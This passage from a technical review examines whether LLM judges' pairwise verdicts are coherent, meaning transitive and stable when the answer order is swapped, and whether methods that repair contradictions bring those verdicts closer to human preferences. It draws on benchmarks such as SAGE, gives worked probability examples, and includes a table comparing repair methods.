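A more cautious approach is to remove contradictory labels without replacing them. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this to the data used to train LLM judges. It draws the labels as a graph, with arrows from winner to loser, and looks for strongly connected components, which are groups of answers that can all reach one another by following the arrows. Every cycle lies inside such a group. In the running example, A, B and C form one group and D stands alone. The method removes the labels that cause non-transitivity and keeps the rest. On AlpacaEval, judges trained on the filtered data showed a 13.8% reduction in non-transitivity. This can't be compared directly with REPAIR's results, because Liu and colleagues added most of the contradictions in REPAIR's data themselves.

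Yu, Liu and colleagues also had people check the labels. Annotators agreed with each other 34.4% of the time on the discarded pairs and 52.6% of the time on the remaining pairs. The model's labels matched human judgments on 51.2% of the discarded pairs and 80.6% of the others. By looking for cycles, the filter had thus found pairs on which people had no clear shared preference, and any definite order that a ranking method gave these pairs would mostly lack a basis in human preferences. In simple cases, though, REPAIR also discards labels. A, B and C in the running example have equal win-loss rates, so REPAIR would keep only their three comparisons with D, as would a filter that dropped every label among A, B and C. The human check is good evidence that the discarded labels were unreliable, but it doesn't measure whether the judge trained without them agrees better with people.

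Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, deal with contradictions in a judge's verdicts when those verdicts serve as rewards for training another model. They define the Cycle Incidence Rate as the share of questions on which the judge's verdicts contain at least one cycle. On RewardBench 2, with four answers per question, the rate was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 62.5% for coin tosses without ties. The measure needs no human labels, but a judge can lower it by declaring more ties. When Qwen3-32B was prompted to call a tie whenever in doubt, its rate was 2.3%, against 5.7 to 6.7% with three other prompts, but its accuracy was also lower, at 76.8% against 82.0 to 85.7%.

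Their method, Topological Consensus Rewards, ranks the answers with the same shortcut as PGED, deletes the verdicts that contradict the ranking, and rewards each answer by its remaining wins minus losses. They trained Qwen3-14B five times with each method and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult questions. The model scored 52.9 with their method, 51.6 with plain win rates, 51.6 when they broke cycles by deleting random verdicts, and 51.0 when they reversed random verdicts instead. They conclude that deleting a doubtful verdict is safer than reversing it, but the gap of 0.6 points between random deletion and random reversal is only about one standard error. The gap is also weak evidence about REPAIR, which chooses labels to reverse because they contradict an estimated ranking. In a cycle of three with one wrong verdict, reversing one at random changes a correct verdict two times out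 of three.

Even the 1.3-point advantage of Topological Consensus Rewards over plain win rates is uncertain. HodgeRank, the least-squares method, scored 52.5 in the same experiment, 0.9 points above win rates. When every pair has a verdict, HodgeRank's scores are proportional to wins minus losses, so after the normalisation used in training, its rewards differ from those of win rates only in how ties are handled. Only about 8% of the verdicts were ties, so HodgeRank's lead suggests that much of the 1.3-point advantage could be chance. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* provides similar evidence for rankings of summaries. Removing the smallest possible set of contradictory verdicts gave the best ranking for one of four judges and did no better than plain win rates for the other three.

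## Does a more coherent judge agree more with people?

Coherence could be related to accuracy in two ways. Across judges, the ones that contradict themselves least may also make the fewest mistakes. For a single judge, removing its contradictions may bring its verdicts closer to people's. The first can be true without the second, because a strong model's ability to tell the answers apart may make it both coherent and accurate.

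### Coherence and accuracy across judges

The main evidence on the first point comes from SAGE, a benchmark that needs no human labels, introduced in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, December 2025). SAGE has 650 questions from RewardBench 2 and real chat logs, with six answers to each. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy set, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers to each question in the hard set. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts per question, each a win, a loss or a tie.

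SAGE then computes two scores, and lower is better for both. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the two orders give different results. The global measure is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that must change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

Feng and colleagues tested thirteen judges released in 2024 and 2025 and found that less coherent judges tended to make more mistakes on labelled data. On LLMBar's adversarial questions, where the worse answer looks more appealing, the rank correlation with error rate was 0.80 for the flip rate and 0.79 for the global measure. On 599 of SAGE's own questions that have reference labels, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.88. These figures are rough because only thirteen judges were tested, and a 95% interval around 0.80 runs from about 0.45 to 0.94.

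More capable judges were not always more coherent. Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters, flipped less often than GPT-5-Chat on both the easy set (12.6% against 14.3%) and the hard set (38.8% against 43.6%). Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most coherent judge, at 7.2% and 25.0%.

### Contradictions set a minimum number of errors

Feng and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a link. If the correct verdicts form a ranking, correcting every wrong verdict would produce a coherent set, so a judge must have made at least as many errors as the minimum number of changes needed to make its verdicts coherent. GPT-5-Chat's verdicts needed 6.70 changes per question on the hard set, so at least 22% of them must have been wrong, whatever the correct ranking is.

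The argument gives no upper limit on errors, because the nearest coherent set may be far from the correct one. A judge that always picks the worse answer needs no changes to be coherent, yet it is wrong every time. A judge that calls every pair a tie also gets a perfect score on both measures. A low SAGE score therefore can't show that a judge is good, although a high score does show that it is unreliable.

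The global measure also adds less information beyond the flip rate than it seems to. When the two orders give conflicting verdicts on a pair, no ranking fits both, so at least one verdict must change. With 15 pairs, the number of changes is at least 15 times the flip rate. For GPT-5-Chat on the easy set, this minimum is 15 × 0.143 = 2.15, and the measured value was 2.16. All thirteen judges were within 6% of their minimum on the easy set and 2 to 12% above it on the hard set. The measure mostly reflects order effects, so its correlations with errors nearly duplicate those of the flip rate.

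This doesn't mean that the judges were nearly transitive. A pair with conflicting verdicts can hide a cycle, because resolving the pair in either direction takes the same number of changes. Suppose a judge prefers A to B and B to C in both orders, but picks whichever comes first when it compares A with C. Changing one verdict resolves that pair as A over C, which also removes the possible cycle. Only contradictions among the more stable verdicts raise the count above the minimum.

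Part of the correlation between flips and errors is simple arithmetic. If a judge names a different winner in each order, it is right once and wrong once. Suppose it does this on a share f of pairs and is right on a share a of the others. Its accuracy over both orders is then

(1 − f) × a + f/2.

With a = 0.8, raising f from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers accuracy from 77% to 68%. So judges that flip more will tend to score worse, even if their stable verdicts are just as accurate.

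### Which kind of coherence, and which kind of accuracy?

Older results suggest that swap consistency is a better sign of accuracy than transitivity. In the scores that Liu and colleagues published for ten judges from 2023 and 2024, swap consistency has a rank correlation with human agreement of 0.93 on summaries and 0.94 on search results, compared with 0.54 on both for transitivity. A judge can earn a high transitivity score by favouring one position, which probably explains part of the difference.

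Liu and colleagues also reworded the comparison prompt ten times and tested several judges with each version. Wordings that made a judge more swap-consistent generally raised its agreement with people, though the link was weaker for Gemma-2-9B than for Llama-3-8B. Someone without human labels could use swap-consistency to choose between prompts, but the arithmetic above would produce some of this correlation.

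For newer judges, the link between coherence and agreement with labels seems to depend on what the labels record. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges, the latest from March 2026, and reports their position bias on MT-Bench and their chance-corrected agreement with labels. The rank correlation between low bias and high agreement, calculated from these figures, is 0.61 on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is correct, but only 0.15 on MT-Bench, whose labels are expert votes. For example, GPT-5.4-mini had little position bias (0.013) but the lowest agreement with the MT-Bench votes, while DeepSeek V3.2 had much more bias (0.094) and the third-highest agreement.

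The 0.15 figure may understate the true link. All 21 judges had similar agreement with the MT-Bench votes, between 0.38 and 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so chance strongly affects their ranking. Position bias is also measured as a net figure, so it misses flips that cancel out. Still, it makes sense that a consistent judge would do better at finding correct answers than at predicting preferences, which depend partly on taste.

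Brocai and Becker argue that overall consistency is a poor guide to ranking quality because most flips occur on close pairs, which matter little for the final ranking. They compared six judges' rankings of school texts and student essays with human rankings. Across the twelve results, the correlation between swap consistency and ranking quality was 0.56 and not statistically significant. On the quarter of pairs furthest apart in the human ranking, it was 0.90. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs when the order of the two texts was swapped, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4-nano kept its verdict on 78% of pairs, and its correlation was 0.69.

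They also simulated judges that all matched human verdicts on exactly 60% of pairs. The judges whose errors fell on pairs of items far apart in quality produced clearly worse rankings, so even a judge's agreement with humans on pairs can be misleading if the aim is a good ranking.

These results don't contradict SAGE. With twelve data points, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from almost zero to 0.86. SAGE also compares coherence with errors in individual verdicts, whereas Brocai and Becker compare it with rankings based on both orders, in which many of the flips have already cancelled. Their advice to look at distant pairs is sensible, but it requires a ranking good enough to show which pairs are distant.

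### Fixed rubrics, panels and fine-tuned judges

Feng and colleagues used SAGE to test several ways of making a judge more coherent. They suspected that judges apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question, a tendency they call situational preference. To prevent this, they had the judge write one set of criteria per question and apply it to every pair. In relative terms, the flip rate fell by 16.1% and the global measure by 11.0%. Shifting criteria seem to cause some of the contradictions, but most remained.

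Panels of judges lowered the flip rate slightly. Combining three strong judges gave a rate of 24.5% on the hard set, compared with 25.0% for the best of the three alone. For three weaker judges, the figures were 40.0% and 41.5%. Having copies of one model debate before the verdict usually raised the flip rate. With Qwen3-4B, it rose from 12.9% to 33.4% on the easy set and from 38.6% to 65.1% on the hard set. Debate appeared to help Qwen3-30B on the hard set, where the rate fell from 64.9% to 51.8%, but the same model's rate without debate was 41.3% in the main experiment.

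Five of the six fine-tuned judges flipped less often than the models they started from. The best of them, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, cut its flip rate on the hard set from 57.3% to 44.0%, still well above Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate. JudgeLRM-3B's rate rose from 68.7% to 75.7%, and Feng and colleagues suggest that it learned biases from its training data.

None of these experiments shows whether the judges became more accurate. A fixed rubric, for example, would make a judge more coherent even if the rubric rewarded the wrong things.

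SAGE also shows that a judge's scores can disagree with its direct comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer separately and also compared the answers directly, and it preferred the higher-scoring answer in 68.5% of easy pairs and 32.5% of hard ones. Ties probably account for part of the mismatch on the hard set. But when the two methods produce opposite winners, at least one of them must be wrong, however coherent each is on its own.

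### Consistent judges that match people poorly

Several studies from 2026 found judges that were stable but disagreed with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B score 300 answers three times each, from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen did for 92.3%. But the correlation with the average score from nine people was only 0.28 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen, so the more repeatable judge agreed with people less. Disagreement among the nine people can't explain these low correlations, since their scores correlated with each other at 0.97 on average.

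This experiment measured repeatability, not coherence. But sorting the answers by average score gives a ranking with no contradictions, and that ranking still matched people's ranking poorly. The judges are small models from 2024, and a very weak model wrote all the answers, so the result may not apply to harder comparisons between good answers.

A judge can also give the same verdict on repeated runs when that verdict depends heavily on the order of the answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for repeatability, the highest of the judges tested for it, but also had the largest position bias, 0.192. Its agreement with the correct answers on JudgeBench was the third lowest of the 21 judges. Yagubyan found that a majority vote over 11 runs was enough, on average, to recover a judge's own 50-run verdict 95% of the time, but that verdict can still be wrong.

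Different judges can also share a stable error. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 to rate GPT-5.4's analyses of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Agreement among the judges on how comprehensive the analyses were was 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each judge's ratings had a correlation of between 0.16 and 0.33 with the average rating from three senior law students. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent with each other but can't replace human evaluators.

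That conclusion is reasonable, but the correlations may understate how good the judges are. The students agreed with each other at only 0.09 on the same scale. They were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but most of their ratings were near the top of the scale, so there was little variation to agree on. If 0.09 is the reliability of a single student, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23. Even a judge that captured the students' shared view perfectly would correlate with their average at only about 0.48. The students and the judges also ranked the three prompts used for the analyses in the same order.

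*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) provides a clearer case of shared error. Four judges from different companies assessed whether a medical AI had expressed appropriate uncertainty. Across 50 items, GPT-5.5 accepted 16 responses that the human reference rejected, and rejected only one that the reference accepted. The other three judges leaned the same way, with counts of 16 to 3, 12 to 3 and 10 to 4. A majority vote can't correct a bias that all the judges share. However, the gap is partly due to the choice of reference, because the paper compares the judges with the stricter of its clinicians.

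Such results may arise partly because a judge can easily achieve stability by ignoring differences. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) made small edits to texts, some changing a claim's meaning and others only its style. Seven judges that were about equally good at ignoring the style edits scored 0.945 for stability but only 0.319 for responding to changes in meaning. They detected when a claim became broader but mostly missed when it became more definite.

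### When does removing a contradiction help?

A small model shows why repairing one judge's verdicts may not make them more accurate. Suppose the true order of three answers is A, B, C, and the judge gets each pair wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. Its verdicts form a cycle in two cases:

| Verdicts | Wrong | Probability | Correct before repair | Correct after reversing one at random |
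|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 1 | 12.8% | 2 | 1.67 |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | 2 | 3.2% | 1 | 1.33 |

A cycle therefore appears 16% of the time. Reversing any one of its three verdicts removes it, but in the more common kind of cycle two of the three are right, so a random choice usually reverses a correct one. Repairing every cycle this way makes the judge perfectly coherent but lowers its expected accuracy over all sets of three from 80.0% to 78.9%.

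Even if the method reversed only wrong verdicts, accuracy would rise to just 85.3%, because most mistakes cause no cycle. The judge makes at least one mistake in 48.8% of sets, and only a third of these sets contain a cycle.

When one of the three verdicts in a cycle is wrong, the other two are correct. Reversing the weakest preference makes all three correct if that preference was the wrong one, but leaves only one correct if it wasn't. Repair therefore increases accuracy on average only if the weakest preference is the wrong one more than half the time.

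Soft verdicts can help here, but the advantage may be small. In the running example, the judge prefers A to B at 0.8, B to C at 0.7 and C to A at 0.6. Suppose these probabilities are well calibrated, the errors are independent and a true ranking exists. Because the three preferences form a cycle, they can't all be right, and the probability that the preference for C over A is wrong rises from 0.4 to 0.59. Reversing that preference raises the expected share of correct verdicts from 57% to 63%. If the judge is overconfident on some pairs and underconfident on others, its weakest preference may not be its least reliable, and the gain could disappear.

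Larger sets of answers give more evidence about each pair. In a set of three, only one other answer can provide indirect evidence on whether A is better than B, while in a set of 16, 14 others can. If A beats most of them and B loses to most of them, a single verdict for B over A is probably a mistake.

Aggregation improves the ranking as a whole by getting distant pairs right, but it can make close pairs worse. If a judge with the same 20% error rate compares every pair of 16 answers and they are ranked by total wins, about 86% of pairs end up in the right order, by a normal approximation. Answers eight places apart are ordered correctly 98% of the time. Neighbours are ordered correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the judge's direct verdicts, because chance errors in their comparisons with the other 14 answers can easily outweigh the result of their own comparison.

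All this depends on the judge's errors differing from pair to pair. A judge that always prefers the longer answer has no contradictions to repair, and the indirect evidence doesn't help because every comparison contains the same error.

### Human agreement before and after repair

The table compares the repair methods from the earlier sections. For the trained judges, "before" means a judge trained similarly but without the repair. All scores are multiplied by 100.

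| Repair | Source | Measure of agreement | Before | After | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order averaging | Liu and colleagues | Rank correlation with human ratings, mean of five judges | 34.3 | 37.1 | Twice as many queries |
| Summing probabilities instead of recording ties | Wang, Song and colleagues | Match with human-checked labels, GPT-4o | 78.7 | 81.5 | Sets with a violation fell from 11.7 to 2.8% |
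| Round robin instead of a fixed baseline | Xu, Ruis and colleagues | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, with length control | 95.0 | 96.4 | About 40 times as many calls |
| Removing the fewest contradictory verdicts | *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* | Kendall correlation with human ranking, mean of four judges | 50.0 | 50.0 | No cycles left |
| Weighting judges by estimated reliability | Qian and colleagues | Rank correlation with human ratings, eight judges | 49.4 | 50.5 | Best single judge reached 50.4 |
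| Beam search instead of merge sort | Liu, Zhou and colleagues | Rank correlation with human ratings, mean of nine tests | 35.9 | 38.1 | About 2.5 times as many queries in one test |
| Reward only if both orders are right | Whitehouse and colleagues | Accuracy on checkable answers, 8B judge | 58.8 | 58.3 | Flips fell from 36.8 to 28.7% |
| Training on implied pairs | Liu and colleagues | Match with human labels | 70.3 | 70.1 | Transitivity rose from 91.9 to 95.4, swap consistency from 88.4 to 91.2 |

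The methods that mainly removed contradictions, by deleting verdicts, rewarding consistency or training on a repaired ranking, changed agreement by at most half a point. The methods that raised it by one to three points also used more information, from extra queries, probabilities that are lost in hard verdicts, or estimates of which judges to trust. The sizes of the gains aren't comparable between rows, because the judges, tasks and measures differ. The reward experiment didn't use human preferences at all.

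Removing contradictory verdicts did not change average agreement with human rankings. Compared with plain win rates, the repair put one more of the 28 pairs of summarisation systems in the human order for Llama-3.1-70B and one fewer for GPT-4o-mini. The test showed no sign of a benefit, but it is too small to rule out a modest one.

### People are inconsistent too

Human agreement is an imperfect standard because people disagree with each other. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students judge the answers to 50 SAGE questions, giving the two orders of each pair to different people so that no one could remember an earlier verdict. The flip rate was 14.5% on easy questions and 33.2% on hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on the hard set was 25.0%, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the human rate includes differences of opinion between people, while Gemini's shows how often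 a single model contradicted itself.

The global measure shows the same pattern. On the hard questions, people's verdicts needed 6.52 changes, 31% more than the minimum implied by their flip rate, while no LLM judge was more than 12% above its own minimum. This isn't evidence that individual people are less coherent than LLM judges, because majority verdicts can be cyclic even when every individual is coherent.

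Disagreement between people also limits how high any judge can score. If two people agree on 66.8% of hard pairs, a judge that always sided with the majority would match a randomly chosen person on at most about 79% of them, ignoring ties. A judge that scores 75% on such data may be close to the limit.

On subjective tasks, an LLM judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) collected comparisons of arguments from 288 people, who agreed with each other on 56% of pairs. The LLM judge matched the majority on 72%. By the same calculation, a typical person would match the majority on at most about 67%, so the judge did at least as well as an additional human rater would. In Ma and colleagues' comparison of research proposals, two people gave the same verdict 44% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 matched people's verdicts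 64% and 65% of the time. The two judges agreed with each other 82% of the time.

Ties explain much of this. In the same data, people directly contradicted each other on only 10% of pairs, and the judges contradicted people on 7 to 10%. In most of the other mismatches, one side called a tie. Published agreement figures can therefore differ widely depending on how researchers count ties. In *Reliability without Validity*, several judges matched about 85% of the MT-Bench votes with human ties excluded, but their chance-corrected agreement was only about 0.48. How ties were treated probably explains much of this gap, though the paper attributes it to chance agreement. If the three possible labels were equally common, correcting an 85% match for chance would give 0.78.

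A judge that agrees more with people isn't always judging better. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports that a model using only surface features of the answers can reproduce 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. A judge could therefore match more of those votes by relying more on the same features. For tasks with correct answers, agreement with verifiable labels is a better test.

Researchers who want a model to match people's preferences need to know how consistent people are on the same task. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), which studies the monetary values models assign to items, recommends running the same consistency checks on people and models. It treats self-consistency as necessary for a model's answers to reflect a single set of values, but not as enough to show that people share those values.

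Making a judge more coherent can reduce its agreement with people. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. A judge that follows the majority on each pair agrees with a random person 60% of the time, but its verdicts form a cycle. Any ranking goes against at least one of these majorities, so a coherent judge that never declares ties agrees with a random person at most 53% of the time.
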